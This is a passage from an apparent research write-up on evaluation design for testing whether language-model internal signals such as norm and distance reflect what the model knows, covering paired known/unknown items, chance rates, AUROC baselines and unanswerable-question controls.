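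*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of how models represent diagnostic evidence, suggests a stricter rule, since it counts a pair of related questions only if the prediction is correct for both. Under a similar rule, an item in this test would pass only if the known fact ranks above the unknown one in both the direct and meta wordings. A useless score would pass 25% of items if its two rankings were independent, but up to 50% if direct and meta questions about the same village have nearly the same vector. Randomly swapping the "known" and "unknown" labels within items would show where the chance rate falls between 25% and 50%.

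For a single wording, about 150 items give a one-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting a score that ranks 60% of them correctly.

The main alternatives to norm and distance are a text-only classifier, page views and the model's own reply to the meta question. In that reply, the probability of "Yes" is a better measure than the word itself. The model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions still favored "yes" over "no" more strongly when it was correct, with an AUROC of 0.89. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as a baseline for medical questions. On trivia, the same baseline reached an AUROC of at most 0.68 in Park and colleagues' tests before they trained their models, so norm and distance have only a modest score to exceed there.

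The same design works for unanswerable prompts if a question with no answer replaces the unknown fact. For example, a question about the currency of Atlantis can be matched with one about the currency of Japan. Invented entities, future events, false premises and unrecorded details each need separate items and a separate AUROC, because strong results on one kind could hide failure on another.

Atlantis has no currency, whatever the model has learned, so a classifier that sees only the question's text could in principle get every such question right. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* makes this objection to Yin and colleagues' unanswerable questions, whose labels are the same for every model. A norm or distance that flags the Atlantis question may be useful, but only the items about real villages test whether that signal depends on what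 the model knows.
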